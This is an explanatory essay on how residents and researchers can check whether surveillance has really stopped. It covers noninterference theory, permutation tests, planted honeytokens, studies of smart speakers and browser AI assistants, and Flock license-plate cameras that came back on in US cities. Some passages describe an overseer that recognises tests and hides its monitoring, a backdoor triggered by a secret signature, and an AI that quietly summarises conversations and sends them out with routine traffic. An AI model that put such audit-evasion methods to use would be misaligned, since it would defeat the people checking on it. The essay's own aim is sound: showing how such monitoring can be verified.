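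A watched person has more reason to worry about a false all-clear than a false accusation, although the theorems look symmetrical. If she waves at random, a false accusation is very unlikely, because the timer would have to match her waves by luck. A false all-clear requires only an operator that wants to pass the test. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, show how such an operator could proceed. They prove that black-box audits cannot confirm any guarantee of differential privacy, because whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that releases the training data only in response to a valid digital signature. If nobody can forge signatures, an auditor without the key will never trigger the backdoor, however many ordinary queries she tries.

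The website researchers also had an advantage that the resident lacks. They were looking for data use that reached a visible output, the advertisements on a page. A camera can record everything and keep its light green whatever it films. Such a camera has noninterference, since its visible output does not depend on what it films. A perfect test would correctly report noninterference, but the resident would still not know whether the camera was recording her, because the test covers only the light and not what the camera stores.

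Even a correct finding of interference may not identify who is responsible. Tschantz and colleagues could not see what advertisers were telling Google, so they treated Google and its advertisers as a single system. If a visitor's search changes the advertisements she sees, Google may have used the search to choose them, or it may have passed the search to an advertiser that changed its bids. A resident who wanted to know whether a city or its camera contractor had broken the promise to stop monitoring would face the same problem.

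### What observed runs can establish

One difficulty is that nobody can judge noninterference from a single run of a system. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish it from trace properties, which each run satisfies or violates by itself. Their example of a trace property is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A full record of one run shows whether that run obeyed the rule, but noninterference requires a comparison with what the system would have shown if the sensitive input had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property, which belongs to the whole set of possible runs, a hyperproperty.

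"The camera never stores an image" is a trace property, so checking it doesn't require comparing two runs, as checking noninterference does. But the resident still can't check it, because storing an image is an event inside the camera, where she can't see. She could ask about visible effects instead, but to answer that she would need a second run that started from the same point, which she doesn't have.

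Clarkson and Schneider also give an example that bears on software updates. A system can choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they must not depend on the secret. A later version always outputs the secret bit. The original could have produced any of the same outputs, but the new version reveals the secret every time. An auditor who approved the original design, and afterwards checked only that each output was one the design allowed, would pass the new version.

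Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies what a checking program, called a monitor, can conclude from the runs it checks. Its answer may be yes, no or "cannot tell". In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) consider rules that must hold for every combination of runs, such as "any two runs with the same visible inputs have the same visible outputs". They prove that if such a rule can be violated at all, no finite set of runs can confirm it, because another run could always break it. Two runs can be enough to refute it.

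This does not contradict Theorem 1, under which an outsider cannot soundly detect interference, because the two observers receive different evidence. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the monitor separate runs, each with its own beginning, so it can compare them, but the resident's experiments on a live system all belong to one long run.

A monitor can also reach a verdict if the total number of runs is known in advance, since it can wait until it has observed them all. A counting machine that officials destroyed after ten counts would meet this condition, but a city's camera network has no such limit.

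For other rules, observed runs cannot even show a violation. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) study data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. In their formal version, a program with several data sources needs an item if, for any two different values of that item, the program's outputs differ under some setting of the other inputs.

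Suppose the barrier at a car park asks drivers for a number plate and a date of birth, but uses only the plate to decide whether to open. A driver can enter a hundred dates with her own plate and see no difference, but for all she knows the date matters for some other plate. If the possible inputs are unlimited, no amount of such testing can prove that the date never matters.

Someone who knows part of the program can learn more than someone who only watches it from outside. Stucki and colleagues combine observed runs with an automated analysis of the code. They call this approach gray-box because it falls between observing a system from outside and knowing it completely. In the car park, the analysis could establish that the date never affects the barrier, and the monitor could then soundly report a violation. Sometimes the monitor cannot reach a verdict. With unlimited inputs, it can detect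 that a program collects too much, but even with the code analysis, observation cannot conclusively show that a program does not.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, obtain a similar result for opacity. A system is opaque if every run that started in a secret state looks to an ordinary user like some run that started in a public one. Observed runs alone cannot show that a system isn't opaque, because the matching public run may not have happened yet. Chalupa and colleagues therefore give the monitor a "generator", a function that constructs possible public runs for comparison. If none of them matches what the user saw, the monitor can report a violation.

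Opacity is good in a system that protects its users' secrets, but it also keeps people from finding out that the system is recording them.

These gray-box methods depend on the source of their extra knowledge. The generator has to cover every public run the real system could produce, and the code analysis has to examine the program actually in use. If the operator supplies both, it can leave out the part that records people. The mathematics would still be correct, but it would describe a different system from the one deployed.

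### How much a clean test is worth

Few people need the certainty that soundness requires, so it matters how far an imperfect test could change a reasonable person's estimate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a resident thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that monitoring continues. To test this, she might mention an invented crime in a private message and see whether anyone reacts. Suppose the test catches continued monitoring 5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm.

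If monitoring continues, the test comes back clean 95 per cent of the time. If monitoring has stopped, it always comes back clean. After one clean test, Bayes' rule gives:

P(monitoring continues) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.29

One clean result lowers her estimate of the chance that monitoring continues by about one percentage point. If twenty independent tests all come back clean, 0.95²⁰ (about 0.36) replaces 0.95 in the calculation, and her estimate falls to about 13 per cent. She would need 74 clean tests to bring it below 1 per cent.

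These figures assume that the overseer treats a test like any other event. If it can recognise tests and hide its monitoring during them, she will get clean results whether or not it is still monitoring her, so her estimate stays at 30 per cent however many tests she runs. She may also not know whether it can recognise her tests. For that case, the middle column of the table divides the 30 per cent equally between an overseer that never recognises them and one that always does.

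| Clean tests | Overseer cannot recognise tests | She is unsure (half and half) | Overseer evades every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| 20 | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| 74 | 1% | 18% | 30% |

In the middle column, the chance can never fall below about 17.6 per cent, because further clean tests rule out only an overseer that they could have caught. She cannot tell from her results whether the overseer recognised the tests, since an overseer that evades them produces the same results as one that has stopped monitoring. The more capable the overseer, the more of her initial doubt she should assign to evasion, and the less she can learn from testing.

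It is also a strong assumption that the tests are independent. Twenty invented crimes typed on the same phone in one afternoon might all get no reaction for the same reason, perhaps because the overseer was ignoring that phone that day. In the extreme case, they provide no more evidence than a single test. Tests on different days, by different people and through different channels would come closer to the 13 per cent.

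### What the argument leaves open

The two theorems apply only to someone who cannot see inside the system. An inspector who can read the recording camera's code will find the rule about the first image without switching anything on. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) explains that, given a model of a system, a computer can check the simpler hyperproperties efficiently. The computer joins two copies of the system and examines them as one, which turns a comparison between runs into a property of a single run of the combined system. The inspector can also look for code that stores images, and so detect the silent recorder that even a perfect test of noninterference would miss. She still needs evidence that the code she read is the code in the camera.

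Physical control is another way to avoid having to infer whether monitoring has stopped. A resident who puts an opaque cap over a camera's lens knows that the camera cannot film her, however it behaves. But the cap does not affect last month's recordings or the camera around the corner.

Anyone who can accept a small risk of error can still use statistical evidence. A single user with one account and history is badly placed to collect it, but several hundred users would be better placed if they varied their behaviour at random and pooled their results. They would be more likely to discover that an overseer is using their data than to establish that it has stopped.

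The argument also gives no reason to believe that monitoring continues. A resident who starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and who has no useful test, should keep that estimate. She would be wrong to treat the city's inability to convince her as a sign of guilt, because an honest city that had switched off every camera would be just as unable to prove it to someone on the pavement.

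## What tests from outside can show

A person who suspects that an overseer is still monitoring her can sometimes test this by planting a false detail where only the overseer should find it. If the detail later changes how the operator treats her, she has good evidence that the system recorded it. If nothing changes, she learns much less, because the overseer may have stopped monitoring or may have stored the detail without using it. No black-box test can prove either that monitoring continues or that it has stopped, but a well-designed experiment can quantify the risk of wrongly concluding that it continues and keep that risk small.

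### Borrowing from drug trials

Tschantz and colleagues prove that interference is a causal effect in the ordinary scientific sense. A system has interference exactly when changing its sensitive inputs, with all other inputs held fixed, can change the probabilities of the outputs an observer sees. Investigators can therefore test for hidden use of data with the experimental methods used in drug trials.

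They use the example of a scientist who wants to know whether a drug kills mice. She can give a mouse the drug or withhold it, but she cannot see both outcomes for the same mouse, just as a resident cannot relive yesterday without walking past the camera. She therefore takes many mice and chooses at random which ones get the drug. Some would die and others would live with or without it, but random assignment is very unlikely to put all the mice that would die anyway in one group.

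A verifier can test a chat service by running a randomized experiment on accounts. Suppose a service announces that since 1 March it has not used conversations to build profiles of its users. In April, the verifier opens ten accounts and picks five at random. In those five she mentions that she keeps bees, and in the others she types a message of the same length about the weather. She then uses all ten accounts in the same way, and a week later she counts the advertisements and suggestions about beekeeping that each one receives. Because she made up the beekeeping in April, any effect of mentioning it must come from data the service collected after its announcement.

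There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten. If the planted fact about beekeeping has no effect, each account would have received the same count in either group, and all 252 choices were equally likely. Only one of them puts the five highest counts in the beekeeping group, so the probability of that result is 1/252, or about 0.4 per cent.

This calculation is a permutation test, which compares the result with every other way the random draw could have come out. Let y be the list of n results, with the beekeeping accounts first, and let s(y) measure the difference between the groups, for example the average of the first five minus the average of the last five. Then:

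p = (number of reorderings π for which s(π(y)) ≥ s(y)) / n!

Ten results can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. After a perfect separation, 14,400 of those orderings (5! × 5!) separate the groups just as well, because they only shuffle accounts within their own group. The fraction is again 1/252.

Less clear-cut results give larger values of p. If four of the five beekeeping accounts see a beekeeping advertisement and none of the others does, p is 5/210, or about 2.4 per cent. If only three do, p is about 8 per cent, which few scientists would accept as evidence of an effect. A larger experiment can be far more convincing. With twenty accounts in two groups of ten, perfect separation would happen by chance only once in 184,756 draws.

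Tschantz and colleagues chose the permutation test because it assumes little about the system. Many standard tests require that the accounts do not influence each other, but their own experiment suggested that browsers do. They gave a browser an interest in cars and collected the advertisements that Google showed it, sometimes running it alone and sometimes alongside seven other browsers. In all four repetitions, the browser received a wider variety of advertisements when it ran alone. In the first, it received 37 different advertisements alone and 25 alongside the others. A permutation test remains valid even when accounts influence each other, provided that the experimenter assigned them to groups at random and introduced no other difference between the groups. If she opened all the beekeeping accounts on a Monday and the others on a Tuesday, the day might explain the result.

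### What each result is worth

The chance that the operator is innocent depends on p, the verifier's initial estimate and how often continued monitoring would produce the result, so a p of 0.4 per cent does not mean a 0.4 per cent chance of innocence. The table assumes that the verifier starts with a 30 per cent estimate that monitoring continues and counts only perfect separation of the ten accounts as a positive result.

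| Chance that the test exposes continued monitoring | Her estimate after a positive result | Her estimate after any other result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 4% |
| 50% | 98% | 18% |
| 10% | 92% | 28% |
| 0.4% (the operator stores the fact but never uses it) | 30% | 30% |

The verifier's random draw sets the rate of false alarms, whatever the system does. The chance of exposing real monitoring depends on what the operator does with the data, which she doesn't know. A positive result raises her estimate of the probability that monitoring continues to above 90 per cent, even if the test catches only one case in ten. After a negative result, her estimate could be anywhere from 4 to 30 per cent, and she can't tell from the result which row of the table applies.

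In the last row, neither a positive nor a negative result is informative, because either would be due to chance. An operator that stores everything and never visibly uses it is an extreme case, but an operator that keeps recordings for emergencies comes close to it on an ordinary day.

### Planted information

People planted facts to detect copying and leaks long before chat services existed. Some mapmakers included a "trap street", a false or misplaced street that would appear in a rival's map only if the rival had copied theirs. Investigators looking for a leak have used a "barium meal": they give each suspect a slightly different version of a secret, so that the version published in a newspaper points to its source. A honeytoken is a false record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as an invented address in a customer list.

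Someone who gives a different email address to every service she joins is setting her own honeytokens. If a stranger's advertisement arrives at the address she gave only to her insurer, the address came from the insurer. This method helps identify which company was responsible, which Tschantz and colleagues could not do for Google and its advertisers; they had to treat them as a single system. She still cannot tell whether the insurer sold the address or lost it to a thief.

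Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, examined ten AI assistants that people install in the Chrome browser to summarise web pages and answer questions. In one experiment, they invented a user, a rich millennial man from southern California who was interested in horses, and revealed these details through searches and chat. They then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about him and requested three holiday suggestions. They chose horses because a chatbot might recommend hiking to anybody but would be unlikely to guess riding.

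Four of the ten assistants, including Monica and Sider, picked up the man's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and still used them when the researchers asked again in a new browser tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the majority answer. An assistant that answered yes or no at random would give a majority of yes answers half the time, so the control runs, in which the researchers asked the same questions without planting anything, were important.

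The results for the four assistants are good evidence that the software used what it had learned. The results for Perplexity and TinaMind are harder to interpret, because an assistant can answer "no" while its operator keeps the conversation. The researchers faced the same uncertainty when they deleted the accounts' histories between experiments, and acknowledged that the companies' servers might have kept them.

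Encryption does not defeat a test that uses a planted fact (a honeytoken), because the verifier looks for the fact's effects and doesn't need to see it being transmitted. Delay might defeat the test if she ends it after a week and the operator first uses the fact after a month, but she can leave a honeytoken in place for years with little effort. An overseer could also defeat the test by checking facts against other sources. For example, it might ignore a planted claim that someone keeps bees if that person has never bought a hive.

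### Network traffic

A verifier who controls a device's internet connection can check whether data is leaving the device. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, used this approach, among others, to measure how often smart speakers start recording when nobody has said the wake word that should activate them. They played 134 hours of television dialogue, twice in the US and twice in the UK, to speakers running the Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft voice assistants. A camera filmed the lights that show when a speaker is active, and a router measured the traffic. Amazon and Google also let users see a log of recordings, which the researchers compared with the other two signals.

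Encryption hid what the speakers were sending, so the researchers measured how much they sent. They left each speaker idle for a week and noted its highest rate of traffic. Then they asked it a short question at least 135 times and noted the lowest peak that any question produced. They set the threshold for detecting a recording halfway between these two rates. The Amazon Echo Dot sent at most 8.9 kilobytes a second while idle and peaked at 15.5 or more when answering a question, so a threshold of 12.2 separated the two. Apple's HomePod sent up to 146 kilobytes a second while idle and peaked as low as 7 when answering a question. Its background traffic could hide a recording completely, and the traffic test for the HomePod hardly ever agreed with the camera.

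The speakers activated by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour. On some devices, one in ten of these activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. In four cases the camera recorded a speaker lighting up but the company's log had no entry, and in three of them the network traffic suggested that audio had left the device. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the log was incomplete or the company had received audio without keeping it, but they thought such cases too rare to suggest much secret recording.

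Researchers can learn more if they can decrypt the traffic. In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed the code of 17,260 Android apps and ran 9,100 of them on real phones, through a connection that let the team read most encrypted messages. Before each run, they put two photographs of the computer scientist Grace Hopper, a video clip and an audio clip on the phone, in case an app uploaded stored files. A program then tapped the screen at random for up to 16 minutes. The team found 21 cases of apps sending images or video and classed 12 of them as leaks, because the upload was unexpected or unencrypted. The delivery app GoPuff began recording the user's screen as soon as the app opened and sent the video to an analytics company. Android required no permission for this. GoPuff removed the analytics code after the researchers reported it.

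None of the apps appeared to send audio. That is some evidence against the suspicion that phone apps constantly upload what people say, since thousands of apps could have done so and the team's method could recover most kinds of audio file. But the team did not examine what apps do in the background, and its method could have missed audio that an app disguised or separately encrypted before sending. Two voice assistants the team tried, Hound and Robin, turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text.

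Text is much easier to hide than sound. Pan and colleagues looked by hand at every transmission of 100 kilobytes or more and found no further recordings. But the television dialogue in the smart speaker study averaged 131 words a minute. At six bytes a word, an hour of it is about 47 kilobytes of plain text, less than half that cutoff. This averages 13 bytes a second, roughly a thousandth of the threshold for the Echo Dot. An AI overseer that summarised the conversation on the device would need to send even less, and it could wait a month and send the summary with routine traffic.

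The newer study of browser assistants shows how much a traffic test can still find when the verifier controls the computer. Vekaria and colleagues visited 20 websites with each of ten assistants, half of them private pages such as health records, and decrypted the traffic the assistants sent. Merlin collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's website, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. The researchers found no sign that any of the assistants tracked clicks or scrolling when not in use. That result covers only traffic from the browser. Nine of the ten assistants passed requests through their own companies' servers, which the researchers could not observe.

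Users of a chat service can learn little from its network traffic about whether monitoring has stopped. A message has to reach the operator's servers before the service can answer it, and the user's connection looks the same whether those servers then delete the message, analyse it or refer it to the police. Residents cannot examine a street camera's traffic, because they have no access to its connection.

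### Advertisers' bids after Alexa use

Once data is on an operator's servers, a verifier can still look for people or companies that behave as if they had it. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) looked at how much advertisers bid. When a web page loads, advertisers often bid in an automatic auction to show the visitor an advertisement, and on some sites the bids are visible in the browser. Earlier research found that advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about.

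The researchers set up ten Amazon Echo speakers, each with its own account. They gave nine accounts an interest, such as fashion, dating or religion, by installing 50 popular Alexa apps on that subject and having a synthetic voice speak commands to them. The tenth account was a control with no apps. They then visited the same websites with all ten accounts at the same time. Six of the nine interest accounts attracted significantly higher bids from advertisers than the control, even after a correction for the nine comparisons. Some bids reached 30 times the control's average.

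Earlier in the experiment, when the researchers had installed the apps but not yet spoken to them, the bids showed no clear difference between the accounts. But Amazon's records, which the researchers had requested for each account, showed that it had already inferred interests in electronics and home improvement for the health and fitness account. A verifier who had looked only at the bids at that stage might have wrongly concluded that Amazon was not profiling the users.

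The same comparison after the commands gives a rough idea of how much a bidding test misses. Amazon's records listed inferred interests for three accounts: fashion, smart home, and health and fitness. Only the fashion account had significantly higher bids, so the test missed two of the three profiles that Amazon disclosed. Five other accounts had significantly higher bids but no inferred interests in the records that Amazon returned. A verifier who relied on either source alone would have missed some of what the other suggested.

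Unlike the ten-account example, this design used only one account for each interest and one for the control. If the control account attracted low bids for some unrelated reason, all nine comparisons would be skewed in the same direction, however many bids the researchers collected. The lack of any difference before the spoken commands counts against this explanation, as does Amazon's response, which was to update its Alexa privacy pages later to state that it uses these interactions to target advertising.

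Bids can show that advertisers have a person's data, but not that a police force is storing it. The test also works only if the data is unavailable from other sources, so Iqbal and colleagues kept their invented users away from other online services. Dozens of companies already know a real user's habits, so that user could seldom tell which company had given the advertiser the data.

### Repetition and secrecy

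Repeating a test helps when a single run can miss real monitoring by chance. Dubois and colleagues found that most mistaken activations of smart speakers recurred in less than a quarter of their experiments. If a phrase activates a speaker 25 per cent of the time, one test will miss it 75 per cent of the time, but ten independent tests will all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time.

The tests may not stay independent, though. When the researchers replayed the passages that had set off the speakers, the Echo Dots reacted to some of them much less often than before. Some decline was likely, because the researchers had chosen passages that had already triggered a device, but the Echo Dots' decline was larger than the other speakers'. The researchers suspected that Amazon's system was adapting to the audio it received.

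Testing in secret reduces the risk that an overseer will recognise the test and behave differently. Pan and colleagues used real phones because some apps change their behaviour when they detect a simulated one. In the Alexa study, the researchers made their browsing program pause for 10 to 30 seconds between pages so it would look more like a person. An operator would more easily notice the disposable email addresses used in the browser assistant study.

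The test would be harder to detect if it used real people. A verifier could recruit volunteers who have had their accounts for years and randomly select which of them mention a chosen fact, each in their own words and on a different day. The facts could be true ones that the volunteers had never disclosed online, so that they would hold up if the overseer cross-checked them. If the operator could not identify the volunteers, it would risk exposure each time it visibly used anyone's data.

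The verifier also has to keep the list of who mentioned what hidden from the operator, and convince the public that she did not rewrite it after seeing the results. She can do both by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before the test and the list itself afterwards. In the ten-account experiment, she would need to add a long random string to the list before hashing it, because the operator could otherwise hash all 252 possible lists and see which one matched.

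If the overseer detects the test, finding no monitoring is no longer evidence that monitoring has stopped, but any monitoring the test finds is still real. Tschantz and colleagues point out that if Google treated suspected testers differently, an experiment could still prove that information had flowed, but the result might not apply to ordinary users.

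## Disconnecting, covering and removing the sensors

An overseer that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but it cannot film through an opaque bag, however capable it is. Covering, unplugging or removing a sensor lets people rely on what the device can do instead of on a promise that it is not recording. This is the strongest check available to someone with no technical training, because anyone can see that a bag is in place or that a pole is bare. But it applies only to that sensor, and only while the bag stays on or the pole stays bare. In several American cities that gave up Flock Safety's licence plate readers in 2025 and 2026, the sensors did not always stay covered or removed for long.

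### Cameras that came back in 2025

On 26 August 2025, Evanston, Illinois, switched off its 19 Flock cameras and began to end its contract, as it announced in *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (City of Evanston, 2025). A state audit had found that Flock broke Illinois law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to plate data. Flock disputes this. By 8 September, the company had taken down 15 of the 18 cameras that stood on poles. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* reports that Flock put them all back later that month, apparently without the city's permission.

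The city sent a cease-and-desist order on 18 September, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Flock contract termination talks persist after cameras reinstalled, city orders cease-and-desist* (2025). Flock told the newspaper that the cameras were not active and that it would take them down again, but it did not answer the RoundTable's questions about why it had reinstalled them. City staff then covered the cameras with plastic bags. Flock's statement may well have been true, but people in the street could see only whether a camera was covered, not whether it was active.

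Springfield, Oregon, was keeping about 25 new cameras switched off while residents debated them, and its police randomly checked that they were still off. On 8 November, one of the cameras sent the police an alert about a stolen car. According to the Springfield Police Department's *SPD Message November 8th 2025* (2025), Flock's system had detected that the camera was offline and automatically ordered a repair, and a technician had turned it back on the day before the alert. The police switched it off again and promised to delete the data.

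Neighbouring Eugene paused its 57 cameras in mid-October. On 3 December, Ky Fireside, who helped organise opposition to the cameras, checked the web page where Flock publishes figures for the city's system. The page should have shown no vehicles for the previous 30 days, but it showed nearly 8,500. Police ended the contract two days later.

That figure was convincing even though evidence from the operator's side is normally weak. It contradicted what the police believed and had told the public, and Flock had no obvious reason to invent proof of its own mistake. A zero would have been much weaker evidence, since the page could also show a zero if it were faulty or falsified.

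Flock gave its fullest explanation in Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock activated camera during pause, chief says, pushing city to axe contract* (2025). Holly Beilin, a spokesperson, said the company had stopped the cameras from collecting images as soon as Eugene asked, but a separate component, which she called a "compute box", kept running maintenance software. The system generated a work order, and a technician's repair turned the camera on. Beilin understood that this had happened to two cameras, while the police chief knew of only one. She said Flock had no process for cancelling maintenance during pauses because they had been so rare, and that it now blocked maintenance work orders whenever a city asked for a pause.

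Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Eugene and took down its 16 cameras in late October, but Flock's technicians installed two more in late November. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) attributes this to an old work order that should have been cancelled when the city closed its account. Cambridge learned of the new cameras from Flock and ended the contract over what it called a "material breach of our trust". According to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*, a Flock lobbyist told the city council that nobody had accessed data from the two new cameras.

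### Bags and blinking lights

Verona, Wisconsin, voted not to renew its contract with Flock for three cameras, then spent weeks asking the company to collect them. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that Flock told the city not to take the cameras down itself, and that a Flock employee did not know whether the company could disable them remotely. One work order listed the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. Flock attributed the confusion to Verona letting the contract lapse instead of cancelling it midway. The city put black bags over the cameras. The mayor said he was "100% certain" that they had still been working, but did not say how he knew.

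A bag over a camera also works only as long as nobody removes it. CBS News' *Flock cameras removed from Elgin Community College campus* reports that the Illinois college covered its six cameras after Flock refused to cancel the contract. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the college found the bags gone several times. Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, which relays reporting by The Verge, presumes that contractors had come to "fix" the cameras. Flock removed the cameras once the contract ran out.

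In May 2026, police in Dayton, Ohio, stopped using Flock's license plate readers after discovering that outside agencies had run more than 7,000 searches related to immigration enforcement, which city policy prohibited. The city set aside $30,000 to audit the search logs, and workers covered all 72 fixed cameras with trash bags. Accounts of the reason differ. According to *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026), the city said the cameras had been inactive since the suspension and the bags were there to reassure residents. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that the police were unsure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city did not seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down.

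Whether or not all the cameras were off, the bags prevented them from photographing number plates, so residents no longer had to rely on the city's word that they were off.

El Cerrito, California, ended its contract in early June 2026 and required Flock to remove about 40 cameras. More than 70 days later, 23 of them were still up, and a local campaign posted a video of them blinking. KTVU's *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* describes residents turning cameras away from the road, taping over lenses and spray-painting them. Somebody painted "WHY IS IT STILL ON?" on the pavement. A blinking light shows that a camera has power, but not whether it is storing or sending pictures. The residents therefore had good evidence that Flock had not disconnected the cameras, but much weaker evidence that it was still watching traffic.

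### Replacement orders in 2026

Police in Grass Valley, California, announced on 11 August 2026 that they would stop using Flock, and took cameras down themselves. Residents later saw a utility crew putting cameras back at several places. Flock said, much as it had in Oregon, that the cameras were removed before its staff finished processing the cancellation, so its maintenance system classified them as equipment failures and ordered replacements. The police said they had sent termination notices by email and certified mail and received no reply, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

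The change Flock described in December 2025 may not have helped Grass Valley, because it applied when a city requested a pause and Grass Valley had removed its cameras. Departures had also increased. TechSpot cites a count by the campaign group Secure Justice, which found that 90 cities and counties ended contracts in August 2026 alone.

Dayton, Minnesota, gave Flock a more specific instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city's orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras* reports that police there took their cameras down on 20 August, after vandals had damaged some, and that the city council suspended the programme five days later. On 17 September, the police learned of a Flock maintenance order, and the next day the city told the company that the programme was on hold and that it should complete no work orders. A camera went back into service anyway, and staff found a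 second when they searched the rest of the city. The city made this public on 29 September, after residents had noticed the cameras. According to FOX 9's *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to*, nobody outside the company knew why the cameras had been reinstalled.

Plymouth, a few miles away, voted on 22 September to end its Flock contract, with only the mayor against. The next morning, the police suspended all their accounts and notified the company. Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation* quotes the police chief, Eric Fadden, who told The Drive that he had heard nothing from Flock's head office for more than a week. He therefore had staff disconnect the power cords "in order to be sure" that the cameras were not recording plates. The Drive then found a contractor on a ladder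 beside Rockford Road, replacing one of the unplugged cameras. The contractor confirmed that Flock had hired him and that he had a work order, according to a summary of the story on AutoSpies.

Flock said it respected both Minnesota cities' decisions and was working with them to remove the cameras. Dayton's administrator said the company had told him removal would take 60 days.

An automatic maintenance system explains most of these episodes well. In Springfield, Eugene and Grass Valley, a camera stopped responding, software classed it as broken, and a technician who didn't know about the city's decision repaired or replaced it. Dayton is harder to explain this way because the city had objected to work orders before the camera went back into service, though the objection may never have reached the installer. The public evidence does not establish that Flock deliberately defied anyone. But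 the innocent explanation is not very reassuring to residents, because it would mean that the system treats a stopped camera as a fault and monitoring resumes unless somebody remembers to prevent it.

### Owners, accounts and what a city could see

Cities subscribe to Flock's service, and the company owns the equipment. Eugene's police chief declined to cover the cameras because they "don't belong to us by contract," he told Lookout Eugene-Springfield. But the police chief of Crystal, Minnesota, took down his city's cameras and poles himself and stored them in a garage for Flock to collect. TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county* reports that crews in Henrico County, Virginia, removed more than 120 cameras in October 2026 but left the poles for the company. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rogelberg that many cities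 had signed contracts without realising they had no legal or technical way to force Flock to shut the cameras down.

The equipment is also designed to be hard to switch off. According to a Flock installation guide in the files of the City of Everett, Washington, the camera's mains adapter has no ordinary plug and an electrician must wire it in directly, because plugs "can easily be unplugged, presenting a tampering risk". This is sensible for a device meant to catch car thieves, but it means a city can't simply unplug the camera, which would be the easiest way to be sure it is off.

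Closing an account makes it harder for a city to check whether its cameras have stopped. When Plymouth suspended its accounts, its officers could no longer search the cameras' data or see whether the cameras were producing any. El Cerrito's staff could not open Flock's work orders for the removal because the city no longer had an active account. Springfield, by contrast, discovered its reactivated camera only because the police still received alerts from the system. A city therefore has a reason to keep read-only access until its last camera is taken down.

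How people discovered each reactivation depended on how the city had stopped the camera. In Springfield and Eugene, where the cameras stayed on their poles and software kept them off, people found out from a data feed. In Evanston, Grass Valley and Dayton, Minnesota, where the cameras had come down, residents saw them go back up. Cambridge is an exception, since the company reported the new cameras itself. Removing a camera lets any passer-by notice its return, which helps because reactivations can be short. Springfield's camera was on for about a day. An official who visited each camera once a week at a random moment would catch a day-long reactivation only about one time in seven, and only if she could tell from the pavement that the camera was on.

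These are only the cases that somebody noticed, and nobody has published a figure for how many paused cameras collected data undetected. In Surprise, Arizona, which cancelled its contract on 13 August 2026, dozens of cameras were still standing a month later, and the city had no plans to cover them. One resident told ABC15 that he had heard of cancelled cameras elsewhere that still took pictures, but he could not tell whether those in Surprise did.

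### What each measure leaves to trust

The measures can be roughly ranked by how much trust they require. At most, a person has to trust the operator, its software and everyone who can change that software. If the sensor is removed, she only has to trust that nobody puts it back.

| Measure | What it stops | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software switch | Whatever its designer decided it should stop | The operator, its software and anyone able to change either |
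| Indicator light | Nothing | That the sensor cannot work while the light is off |
| Mute button | Sound to other callers, or the microphone itself, depending on the design | That the button does what its label suggests |
| Lens cover | Pictures from that camera | That the cover is opaque and stays on |
| Hardware power switch or disconnected cord | Everything the device senses and sends | That it has no other power source and nobody reconnects it |
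| Removal | Everything that device did in that place | That nobody reinstalls it or has hidden another |

An indicator light is only as reliable as its connection to the sensor. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) studied the built-in cameras of Apple computers made up to about 2008. Apple had linked the green light to the image sensor in hardware so that the light would come on whenever the sensor did. The researchers showed that software could still make the camera film with the light off, without an administrator's password. This result does not apply to every laptop, but users cannot tell by looking whether their own light has a better connection.

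Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses have a small lamp that lights up while they film, to alert the people in front of them. Meta designed the glasses not to record if the wearer covers the lamp, but in October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging about $60 to disable it while leaving the camera working. A bystander who sees the lamp on has good reason to think that she is being filmed, but when it is off, she has to trust that Meta's design works and that the wearer hasn't had the lamp disabled.

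On some smart speakers, the mute button cuts power to the microphones, but in a video call it is usually a request to the software. Yang, West and colleagues (2022), in *Are You Really Muted?*, examined popular conferencing apps and found that they could all still reach the microphone while the user was muted, even though other people on the call heard nothing. One app, Cisco's Webex, continuously sampled the microphone and sent statistics about the sound level to its servers. The statistics contained no speech, but the researchers could use them to identify which of six activities, such as cooking or typing, was going on in the room with about 82 per cent accuracy.

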